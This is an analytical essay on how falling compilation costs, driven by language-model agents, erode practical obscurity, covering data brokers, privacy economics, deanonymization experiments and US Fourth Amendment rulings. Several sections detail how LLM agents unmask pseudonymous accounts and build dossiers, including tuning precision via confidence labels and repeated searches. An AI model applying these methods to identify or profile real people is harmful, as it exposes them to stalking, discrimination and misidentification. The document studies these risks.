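# How falling compilation costs change markets for personal data and privacy

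## How personal data is collected, compiled and sold

Personal data is information about an identifiable person: a home address, a purchase, a hospital visit, a comment on a forum. Shops, apps and government offices collect it in the course of other business. Data brokers, which have no direct relationship with the people concerned, buy or copy it from these sources, combine it and sell it. California requires data brokers to register, and *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 522 on the state's list.

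A record is a single item of information about a person. A file is many records joined together and linked to the person they describe. Compilation cost is the money, time and skill needed to turn scattered records into a file. This cost used to give most people some protection, because nobody had a good enough reason to compile a file on them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have cut it sharply, which affects both what personal data is worth to buyers and how much people can achieve by withholding their own.

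### One person's trail

Nora Ellis, an invented example, is 43, works in a hospital laboratory in Sacramento, and has no reason to think anyone is interested in her. She owns a house, so the county has a deed with her name and address. Her voter registration and divorce left records in other public offices. Her supermarket records her purchases through a loyalty card, and her car transmits how hard she brakes. A free weather app on her phone contains another company's code, which sends out her location. She also posts under a nickname in a forum for people with migraine.

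Brokers get their records from public offices, commercial databases and one another, according to *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here's what's in them* (2026), by The Markup and Consumer Reports. Nora is least likely to notice the route through the weather app. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, describes a hypothetical business that collects people's locations through code in other companies' apps. The business identifies shops and organisations within 500 feet of those locations, then sells them the names and contact details of people who have been nearby. A florist could get Nora's phone number this way even if she had only walked past the shop.

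To build a file, the broker has to know that records from different places concern the same woman. Device identifiers work much better for this than names, which many people share and spell differently. The Markup lists the advertising ID on a phone, the tracking identifier in a smart TV, a home's internet address and a car's vehicle number among the identifiers that brokers may hold. For example, the weather app might know the advertising ID of Nora's phone but not who she is, while the supermarket's app has the same ID next to her name and email address. Anyone who holds both sets of records can match them by that ID and learn that the phone that spent an hour at a neurology clinic belongs to Nora Ellis. Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, says it has profiles of roughly 95% of American adults.

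Her posts about migraine are not in this file because they share no identifier with any other data and are written in ordinary prose, which a program built to join tables cannot use.

### Records, files and inferences

Brokers sell three different products, and discussions of "selling data" often run them together.

Raw records are the simplest kind of personal data sold. A buyer gets a list of events or facts, such as trips, purchases or phone locations, and does any further processing itself. General Motors, for example, sold raw records of its customers' driving to two brokers without the customers' consent.

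Someone who buys a linked file doesn't have to combine the records themselves. In The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), the reporter Colin Lecher described a linked file that Acxiom held on Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon. Reed had requested it as part of a Consumer Reports project that tests new state privacy laws. The file was 58 pages long and covered her income, employment, education, online shopping and charitable giving, as well as the latitude and longitude of her home.

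Inferences are guesses about facts missing from the available records. In the files that Lecher and his colleagues reviewed, Acxiom made predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index, the chance of having a mammogram and the likelihood, on a scale of 1 to 100, of being in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Brokers usually cannot see a person's bank account or medical records, so they estimate income and health from where the person lives, what she has bought and what they know about similar consumers. Nora's estimated income therefore depends partly on what her neighbours have disclosed about theirs.

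The quality of this data is uneven. Reed said that much of her file was wrong, and one report in the same project held six different guesses at a person's age. Some buyers can tolerate these errors. A company that sends out a hundred thousand offers makes money if its guesses are modestly better than chance. But a person whom an insurer turns down because of a bad guess is harmed even if the broker's model is accurate on average.

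### Who buys

Marketing is still the main use. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2014), studied nine brokers and found that they sold data for purposes including marketing and fraud prevention. It acknowledged that consumers got some benefit from this. The recent files are more specific about who buys the data, because states such as Minnesota and Oregon now require companies to name their customers. The Markup counted more than 100, including GEICO, State Farm, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Janssen Pharmaceuticals.

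How a buyer uses the data depends on its business. An advertiser uses it to decide whether to show Nora a car ad. A bank can use her profile to offer her a better or worse sign-up bonus on a credit card. The two brokers that bought General Motors' driving data turned it into risk scores for car insurers, and Gueorguieva and colleagues report that this led numerous customers to lose coverage or pay higher premiums. General Motors settled with the FTC and may not sell individual customers' data for five years. Employers and landlords mostly use personal data through background checks, where a mistaken record can lose someone a job or a flat.

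Police and other government agencies also buy personal data, although the scale is hard to establish. The Capitol Forum's *California Data Broker Registry Reveals Dozens of Brokers Selling Consumers’ Data* (2026) reports that dozens of brokers had sold or shared data with the federal government, law enforcement or foreign adversary countries in the previous year. Brokers fill in these answers themselves, and some get them wrong. After the privacy group EPIC published a list of 33 firms that had reported sales to foreign actors, seven told EPIC that their own entries were inaccurate (*The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California*, 2026). The buyers disclose even less. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) called on Congress to make federal agencies reveal what data they buy and how they use it. Privacy advocates in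 Maryland have accused brokers of breaking that state's law by selling data to police and immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, 2026).

Private individuals face the fewest constraints of any buyers. People-search websites sell addresses, phone numbers and names of relatives to anyone with a payment card, and some stalkers and abusive former partners use them to find people who have moved to get away. Gueorguieva and colleagues also describe a group of Colorado Catholics who bought app location data to track clergy they suspected of being gay, which led to the outing of a priest in 2021.

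Developers of generative AI are a newer class of customer for data brokers. The 2026 California register shows 32 brokers selling to them, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), and nobody outside the AI companies knows much about what they do with the data.

### Why compiling was the expensive step

Collecting records costs little, since they are mostly a by-product of something else. Goldfarb and Que (2023) point out in *The Economics of Digital Privacy* that copying them costs almost nothing. Copying also does not degrade them. The expense was in finding the records about one person, which were spread across many websites in different formats, and in judging whether they were about the same person.

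Brokers dealt with this by keeping to data that a program can join automatically. Once a firm has written a program to match advertising IDs, it can run it on two hundred million people almost as easily as on one, so the cost per person is tiny. This method leaves out everything without a convenient identifier, such as the migraine forum, a cousin's wedding photographs and a paragraph in a local newspaper. To use those, somebody had to read them. An investigator looking into Nora would have to establish which of several women called Nora Ellis the newspaper quoted, notice that a forum member mentions laboratory night shifts and a Sacramento heatwave, and then check the guess against other sources. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such fragments are often harmless individually, and that the work of connecting them has long given people some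 privacy. In practice, only people of special interest, unlike Nora, were worth an investigator's day.

Language models can now read, search and match personal data in ordinary text, without anyone first putting it into tables. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) spent between $1 and $4 per profile on agents that tried to find the real person behind an online account. Paleka and colleagues built agents that answered intrusive questions about volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost.

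### What economists made of privacy

Economists began to argue about personal information in the 1970s, and much of the argument was about whether keeping it private was desirable at all. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), the law professor Posner treated privacy as concealment. He reasoned that people "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and future spouses much as merchants sell goods, so a right to hide one's faults is a bit like a licence to misdescribe the merchandise. An employer who cannot learn about a job seeker's record hires the wrong person and bears the cost. Posner did defend the privacy of conversations, because people who expect eavesdroppers speak guardedly and communicate worse, but he thought most facts about a person belonged in the public domain.

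He applied this to an early form of data broking, in which a magazine sells its list of subscribers. He argued that the magazine should be free to sell the list, because asking each subscriber for permission would cost more than the list was worth and the information was too trivial to do them much harm. That was reasonable when the list was used on its own, but the harm can be greater when a buyer can cheaply combine it with other data. A subscription to a migraine newsletter, combined with Nora's name, address and employer, is a health record that her next employer could use.

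George Stigler, an economist at Chicago like Posner, added in 1980 that regulation would achieve little. People with good credit histories want lenders to see them, so lenders can infer that a borrower who hides hers has a poor one. Jack Hirshleifer disagreed with both men. He argued that information about other people can be worth more to whoever gathers it than to society as a whole, because in some settings it only moves money from the ignorant to the informed, and that rational people will therefore spend too much on gathering it. Acquisti (2024), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, recalls that Hirshleifer also linked privacy to autonomy, which the concealment account left out. In the 1990s Hal Varian argued that a public paper record becomes "more" public once it is digital, because it is cheaper to obtain and people therefore obtain more of it. Varian also saw that a consumer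 may want a shop to know her tastes but not the most she would be willing to pay.

In *The Economics of Privacy*, Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman (2016) surveyed a large literature and found that the effects of disclosure depend on the setting. Disclosure can help or hurt either the person described or the firm that holds the data, and it can raise or lower overall welfare.

One small model in the survey shows how a person can lose even when she owns her data and sells it freely. A monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and the most that each customer would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, its best price is ½. Half the customers buy, the seller earns ¼, and the buyers together keep a surplus of ⅛, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Now let the seller make offers to anyone who proves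 how much the product is worth to her. A customer who values it at exactly the common price gains nothing from buying at that price, so she will reveal her value for almost nothing in return. Once she leaves the anonymous group, the customer with the next higher value is in the same position. This continues until everyone has revealed their value, the price for anonymous customers has risen to 1, and each person pays the most she would be willing to pay. Total surplus rises from ⅜ to ½ because everyone now gets the product, but the seller takes all of it.

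The result depends on a monopolist and on perfectly informative proof. Goldfarb and Que describe models in which competition between sellers prevents this kind of personalised pricing, where a seller charges people different prices based on what it knows or infers about them. They also cite evidence of clear gains from disclosure. In one study of lending, better verified digital data raised the loan approval rate by 35.5% with little change in interest rates, and approvals rose most for borrowers with the worst credit.

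### Externalities and opt-outs

In all these models, a person makes decisions about her own data, but much of what exposes Nora comes from other people. An externality is a transaction's effect on someone who took no part in it, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours' washing. A data externality arises when one person's sharing reveals something about another. Goldfarb and Que give the example of a genetic database, which needs to cover only 2% of a population to identify nearly everyone in it, because relatives share DNA. If Nora's cousin sends a saliva sample to a testing company, Nora becomes easier to identify even though she did nothing. Data externalities can also be beneficial, as when many people's searches give early warning of an epidemic.

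The main tool that American privacy law gives individuals is the opt-out, a person's instruction to a company to stop selling, sharing or keeping data about them. About twenty states have followed California in passing consumer privacy laws of varying strength, and Californians can now send a deletion request to every registered broker at once. An opt-out binds only the company that receives it, so it doesn't affect a deed in county records or a cousin's saliva sample, or stop a stranger from building a new file from public pages. Getting out of brokers' databases removed much of the danger when brokers held the only affordable files.

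Falling compilation costs raise two questions about this arrangement. The first is whether a single record becomes worth more because a buyer can easily combine it with others, or less because the buyer could have worked it out anyway. The second is whether individual choice can still protect someone like Nora Ellis when the records that reveal information about her include many she never supplied and some that no broker holds.

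## What it costs to compile a file on one person

A stranger who wants a file on Nora Ellis faces five costs. He has to find the sources that mention her, extract the facts from them (which can mean reading hundreds of posts on the migraine forum), match the records to the right woman, check the result, and bear the risk of breaking privacy law.

Each cost depends on where he starts. If he has Nora's name, most of the work is searching, and the main danger is confusing her with someone who has the same name. If he has only the nickname, he must deanonymise her, which means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous profile. Researchers tested both starting points in 2026.

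### Which costs have fallen

Language models cut the cost of extraction first. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system of four agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step, to extract personal attributes from pseudonymous posts. Lermen and colleagues put the system's accuracy at 85–92%. But Du and colleagues still searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched those attributes.

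By early 2026 agents could do the searching and matching too. Checking has also become cheaper, though an attacker who needs to be sure still has to pay for several rounds of it. Legal risk has probably changed least, because a broker that builds files with a language model has much the same legal duties as one that employs clerks. An abusive former partner is unlikely to have worried much about privacy law, so for them automation removes nearly the whole cost.

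### From an anonymous account to a name

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their forum profiles, so the researchers already knew who each person was. A language model summarised what each person had written, and the researchers removed names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search. They kept employers, universities, locations and hobbies. An agent then searched the web for someone who matched each summary.

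The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess in almost all the other cases. Recall is the share of all targets that an attack identifies correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of its identifications that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%.

At $1 to $4 a profile, the 338 attempts cost between $338 and $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 correct identifications. That doesn't include the work of finding out which tenth of the names are wrong, or of compiling a file once the attacker has a name. Even so, Lermen and colleagues think a human investigator would have needed hours for the same task.

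When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed and how much the search engine did. The researchers therefore built a second attack out of separate stages and ran it on a fixed set of accounts. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model first summarized what each person had written. A program converted the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest candidates for each target. A language model then read through the 100 and chose one or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The attacker can trade recall for precision by discarding low-scoring matches.

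For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 method that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It needs data in tables, so they gave it attributes such as employer, city and programming language. At 99% precision, it found 0.1% of the targets. The numerical search on its own found 4.4%, and adding the stages in which models read and compared the candidates raised this to 45.1%. The exact figure is uncertain, because the same paper gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision in a separate test of different pool sizes. Most of the gain came from judging a shortlist, which used to take up much of an investigator's time.

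### From a name to a file

For *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference and gave an agent only each person's name and affiliation. The agent searched, read, noted what was missing and searched again. The researchers checked every fact by hand, and three PhD students in computer science did the same task for comparison.

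| Who compiled the file | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| PhD students (average of three) | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise their result as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but those figures come from different runs. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes, while GPT-4o was fast but refused to work on 30% of the targets. The price seems accurate. Gemini processed about 565,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies bill for) per person, and even if all of them were billed at the higher rate for text the model writes, the total would be $2.83.

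The comparison with humans is limited because the students were not trained investigators and apparently stopped after about 15 minutes. They also made no mistakes, while a typical Gemini file contained about seven false facts.

In a second study, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked their own files. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It combined the locations on one volunteer's posts about cafés, weekend outings and expensive restaurants to work out the person's weekly travel between two cities, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the person was. None of this appeared in any single post. About half the participants were scholars, who leave unusually full public records, so Chen and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

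More detailed files cost more. Paleka and colleagues had agents write long dossiers on volunteers, who estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce theirs. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, each dossier cost about $100 and contained about 12,800 words and 12 photographs. In the separate test against professional investigators, the agents cost $16 and the investigators nearly $300.

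Of the roughly 140 people profiled, 89 read their whole dossier and rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. In one case the agent worked out a man's home address from his family's email domain, which contained the street's initials and the house number. He did not think the address was recorded anywhere online. The 30 hours are the volunteers' guess, and few of them had probably compiled a dossier before. But even if the work took only 10 hours, it would cost $500 at an illustrative $50 an hour, five times what the agent cost.

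### What newer models changed

For some targets, the cost of finding sources is now almost zero because the sources were in the model's training data. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single anonymous text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, named the author of 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews that had never been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

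Success depends heavily on the model. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), another Chinese press report, lists scores on the peer reviews of 55.4% for Fable 5.2, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Success also depends on how much of the author's writing was in the training data. The reviewers were researchers, most of whom presumably had papers online under their own names. Nora has published nothing under hers, so a model has no style to recognise, and linking a comment to a Reddit username does not reveal who the user is.

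In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 set-ups of models from several companies on 822 invented interviews. Each interview was based on the public life of a real person who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit, with names removed. The five best set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a company that monitors its own service for misuse cannot stop someone from identifying people this way elsewhere. Without web search, these two models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the people.

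Spending more on each target brought a limited gain in accuracy. When Wen and Li had GPT-5.6 Terra reason at length, it processed almost four times as much text per interview, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 48.1%. Removing more names from the interviews did not prevent most identifications. After an automatic tool masked more names in a sample of 143 interviews that had been identifiable, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a date.

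### How far the results reach

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Practical obscurity is the protection information has when it is not secret but is laborious to find and combine. The experiments support this conclusion for people who have left a detailed trail under their own names, but are much less convincing for everyone else.

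The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to watch what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most. The agent correctly identified nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, at 90% precision. At the same $1 to $4 a profile, each correct identification cost $4 to $16. Many of these users had discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

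People are much easier to match when they reveal more. In another test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between two sets of film forums and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Occupation also matters. Averaged across Wen and Li's 15 set-ups, the models confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's employer, subject and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same credits.

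Real anonymous texts have been harder to trace to a person than constructed ones. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and believe they identified nine. Wen and Li tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when they repeated the search. They mostly used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so a stronger one would probably find more. No one can be certain of either set of matches, because the true identities are not public.

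### When most accounts have no match

In most of these tests, every target had a matching profile for the attacker to find. A real attacker doesn't know whether the person behind a forum account has a LinkedIn page, or which of several million people to compare the account with.

The attack becomes less effective as the number of candidates grows, but the decline is gradual. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but no one has run the attack at those sizes. Success falls more sharply with cruder methods. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes an attempt to link anonymised chatbot conversations to their authors by numerical similarity alone, which succeeded for 50–75% of users in a group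 of about 30 and for at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500. The small and large groups came from different collections of conversations, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Missing matches are a bigger problem than large pools, because they lower precision. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of those that the attack matches correctly, and F is the share of those that it matches to the wrong person. W is the share of accounts without a match for which the attack names somebody anyway. Suppose an attack correctly matches half the accounts that have a match (T = 0.5), matches none of them to the wrong person (F = 0), and names somebody for 1% of the accounts without a match (W = 0.01). If half of all accounts have a match, 98% of its identifications are right, but if only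 1% have a match, about a third are right, even though T, F and W are the same.

Using this formula on split Reddit histories, the researchers estimate that their attack would still find 9% of the identifiable people at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This seems to me the most doubtful number in the paper. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match, and the attack would find 90 of them. To reach 90% precision, it could name the wrong person only ten times across the other accounts, or about once in a million. The test included 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure so low a rate, so the estimate must rest on a threshold at which the attack made no errors on those 5,000. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, a test of this size would still show no errors more than a third of the time, but among ten million accounts the attack would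 produce about 2,000 wrong names alongside its 90 right ones.

Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles than about the test profiles, even if he makes fewer right ones. But if right guesses fall while wrong ones stay constant, precision falls too. Their web agent gave about 67 right names and 7 wrong ones for every 100 test profiles. If ordinary people were a tenth as easy to identify, it would give about 7 of each, and each correct name would cost $15 to $60. The stricter attack, which had 99% precision on the test profiles, would lose much less precision. Its right names would fall from about 45 per 100 profiles to 4.5, with roughly 0.5 wrong ones, so about nine in ten of its names would still be correct.

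### Wrong matches

A failed attack often names the wrong person. When the right person appeared in Wen and Li's search results but the model gave a different answer, 81.6% of those answers named a specific wrong person. If an employer wrongly concludes that another laboratory worker in Sacramento wrote Nora's posts about migraine, that woman may lose a job over an illness she does not have. She is unlikely to find out why, and she could not have prevented it by being careful about what she posted.

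Attackers can reduce such errors by asking the model how confident it is and discarding the less confident answers, which costs almost nothing. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had marked as high confidence, the precision of the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the reliability of these labels varies between models. Only 44% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were correct, against 97% of those it marked "very high". An attacker therefore needs to test a model on cases with known answers to learn how far to trust its labels.

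Someone compiling a file can also repeat the search. Wen and Li did this with the real interviews, running up to four searches on each person and keeping a match only if the same name came up at least three times. Of 72 interviews for which a search had named an individual, 42 passed. At the prices that Lermen and colleagues paid, four searches would cost $4 to $16 for each person checked, and they would not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. An insurer or an employer might pay for that, since a lawsuit costs far more. A scammer who writes to thousands of people has no reason to, because his errors harm the people he mistakes for someone else.

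## Practical obscurity: privacy that rests on cost

Practical obscurity protected Nora Ellis even though a stranger could legally have compiled a file on her. This protection lasts only while compiling the file costs more than the file is worth.

Nora's divorce is obscure but not secret, because anyone may ask for the papers. Her diagnosis would be secret if only she and her neurologist knew about it. Information is anonymous when nobody can connect it to a name. Nora's forum posts are anonymous to the other members only because her identity is obscure. The posts contain clues to who she is, but following them up used to be too tedious for anyone to bother.

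The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed another account of privacy, contextual integrity, in 2004. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu 2026) summarises it as the view that every setting has its own norms about what people may share there and who may pass it on. A patient may tell her doctor about a symptom, but the doctor may not tell her employer. Contextual integrity is a judgement about whether a flow of information is appropriate, while obscurity is a fact about how much effort the flow takes. A clinic receptionist who rings Nora's boss about her migraines breaks a norm with almost no effort. A genealogist who spends a month in the archives on Nora's ancestors overcomes a lot of obscurity and probably breaks no norm.

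Ogbogu gives a case where both ideas are useful. A Reddit user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. The user meant to share a complaint about traffic, not a location, so the inference violates the forum's norms. Obscurity explains why this seldom mattered before, when hardly anyone would have spent an afternoon working out where a stranger lived.

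### When a file is worth compiling

Let g be the gain someone expects from compiling a file on a particular person, allowing for the chance that the file is wrong. Let c be the cost of compiling it, including any legal risk. Someone compiles the file if g is greater than c. Obscurity therefore protects everyone whose g is below c, whether or not they have been careful about their privacy.

When the cost of compiling a profile falls, the people who lose this protection are those for whom the gain from profiling lies between the old cost and the new one. Their number depends on how gains are spread across the population, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of people worth more than a given amount is inversely proportional to that amount, and that one adult in 1,000 is worth more than $300. If the cost falls from $300 to $3, the share worth profiling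 rises to one adult in ten. Among about 270 million American adults, that is an increase from 270,000 to 27 million.

The two costs are close to what Paleka and colleagues paid professional investigators and what Chen and colleagues paid for an agent's file, though the two jobs were not the same. The factor of 100 comes entirely from the assumed tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large gains become rare. Other tails with the same starting point give very different answers:

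| Assumed spread of gains | Worth profiling at $300 | Worth profiling at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share falls in proportion to 1/√g | 0.1% | 1% |
| Share falls in proportion to 1/g | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share falls in proportion to 1/g² | 0.1% | 100% |
| One person in 1,000 is worth $10,000, everyone else 50 cents | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the third row, everybody is worth profiling once the cost drops below about $9.50. In the last row, the fall in cost doesn't change who is worth profiling, because no one's value lies between $3 and $300. Which row applies probably depends on the buyer. Advertisers make a little money from almost everyone, but they could already buy cheap files from brokers. A stalker has one target, who may be worth far more than $300 to him, so the lower price matters less to him than no longer needing an investigator's skills.

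The person compiling a file weighs his own gain against his own cost and ignores Nora's loss. Suppose an employer would gain $20 from learning that she has a chronic illness, and she would lose a job worth thousands. The employer won't compile the file at $300 but will at $3, so the fall in cost removes her protection from a harm much larger than the employer's gain. A legislature can restore some of that protection, because legal risk is part of c. A 1% chance of a $30,000 penalty adds $300 to the expected cost of a file, at least for a buyer who believes the chance is 1%.

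### How American courts came to protect it

The phrase "practical obscurity" entered American law through *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for its rap sheet, or criminal record summary, on Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that any arrests or convictions on the sheet were already public, since some court or police station had recorded them. The Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold it. Justice Stevens saw a vast difference between papers that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses around the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The ruling left the local papers open to anyone who asked. It also does not restrain a private person who compiles the same facts, because the Court was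 interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies release.

Most later cases concern the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant before searching. In 1983 the Court held that police who followed a car using a radio beeper had not conducted a search, because anyone could have seen the car on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The majority decided the case on the narrow ground that attaching the device was a trespass. Five justices, writing or joining separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy in itself. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones. Watching a car for four weeks would have required a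 large team of agents and several vehicles, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

The Court returned to the issue in 2018, in the case of a robbery suspect named Carpenter. Police had obtained at least a week of his phone's location records from a wireless company without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. The Court declined to apply the doctrine to these records because they were so revealing and because people need a phone to take part in modern life. It also repeated Alito's point about cost, and said that police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements with the click of a button.

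The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google supplied nameless data on 19 users. The police asked for more data on nine of them and then for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search when they acquired his data, even though it covered only two hours and came from a company. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

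The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. An officer may follow a man for two hours without a warrant, and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why digital tracking should be any different. Justice Kagan answered for the majority that an officer on foot has to decide beforehand whom to follow. Police who can search a database of everybody's movements can choose the two hours they want after the crime. In the threshold model, they no longer need to expect to gain from watching a particular person before the surveillance takes place, because Google has already done it.

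Alito, who had supplied the argument from cost in 2012, dissented. He complained that the only question now is whether police can easily get location information with technology that did not exist in an earlier age. The majority also relied on how much the data reveals and on the fact that users treat it as their own journal, so his complaint isn't quite fair. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the ruling as a modest extension of the 2018 case and finds his warnings of upheaval overblown. But Alito was right that the line between location data and other records is hard to defend. Bank records can show which clinic a person visits and which church she gives money to, and the third-party doctrine still covers them. He put Amazon purchases and Google searches in the same category. Police now need a warrant to demand Nora's location history, but her supermarket purchases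 probably remain outside the Fourth Amendment.

### A rule based on price

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) tried to quantify the reasoning in the *Jones* opinions. The title comes from Alito's joke that an eighteenth-century equivalent of the tracker would have needed a very small constable hiding in a coach. They estimated what it would cost the FBI to follow a suspect for 28 days by various methods, counting an agent's time at $50 an hour.

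| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, one agent in each | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $30 | $0.04 |

From these figures, Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. The beeper made surveillance between two and three times cheaper, which fits the Court's decision to allow it. The GPS tracker was almost 300 times cheaper than the beeper. They concluded that people need constitutional protection from phone tracking, however brief. Twelve years later, in *Chatrie*, the Court reached the same result for phone location data without using a numerical test.

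Their reasoning combines ideas from two legal scholars. Harry Surden argued that high costs work like unwritten privacy rights, and that legislators should supply written ones when technology removes those costs. Orin Kerr argued that courts tighten the rules on police when a new tool makes them stronger and loosen them when it helps criminals. Kerr also complained that judges who ask what privacy people expect are guessing, since very few people know how common surveillance is. Relying on prices at least avoids this problem, as does a rule that stays the same when people's expectations decline. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) warns that when courts and legislators ignore small intrusions, people get used to being watched, and a test based on social norms then protects them less.

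Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they fitted it to a handful of cases they already knew. The result also depends on what one compares. If a method halves in price every year, no single year's drop breaks the rule, but after four years the method costs a sixteenth of what it did. They therefore compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, which leaves a court to decide where a generation begins. The choice of comparison matters for personal files too. Paleka and colleagues' agents were well over ten times cheaper than a person at answering questions, but perhaps only five times cheaper at writing long dossiers.

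Their estimates also leave out the cost of reviewing the data. In 2014, someone still had to work out from four weeks of coordinates that the suspect was visiting a clinic, a mistress or a business partner. The cost of that work also helped preserve obscurity, even for people whose movements the police had already recorded, and language models are now reducing that cost.

### When the government buys the data

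*Chatrie* concerned data that the police forced Google to hand over. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data from commercial sellers, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, lists the Department of Homeland Security, IRS criminal investigators, the Defense Intelligence Agency and police departments as other buyers of personal data. According to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, some agencies do the equivalent of a geofence search without a warrant by using location data from the advertising industry, which could include data from Nora's weather app.

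Government lawyers mostly defend these purchases by arguing that anyone can buy the data, so agencies should be free to buy it too. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, explained that this argument has had some force because the Fourth Amendment does not regulate transactions on the open market, but she concluded that the purchases violate the 2018 ruling. When *End-Running Warrants* reviewed the question in 2023, the courts had not yet ruled on it, and intelligence officials did not read the 2018 ruling as requiring a warrant for commercially available data.

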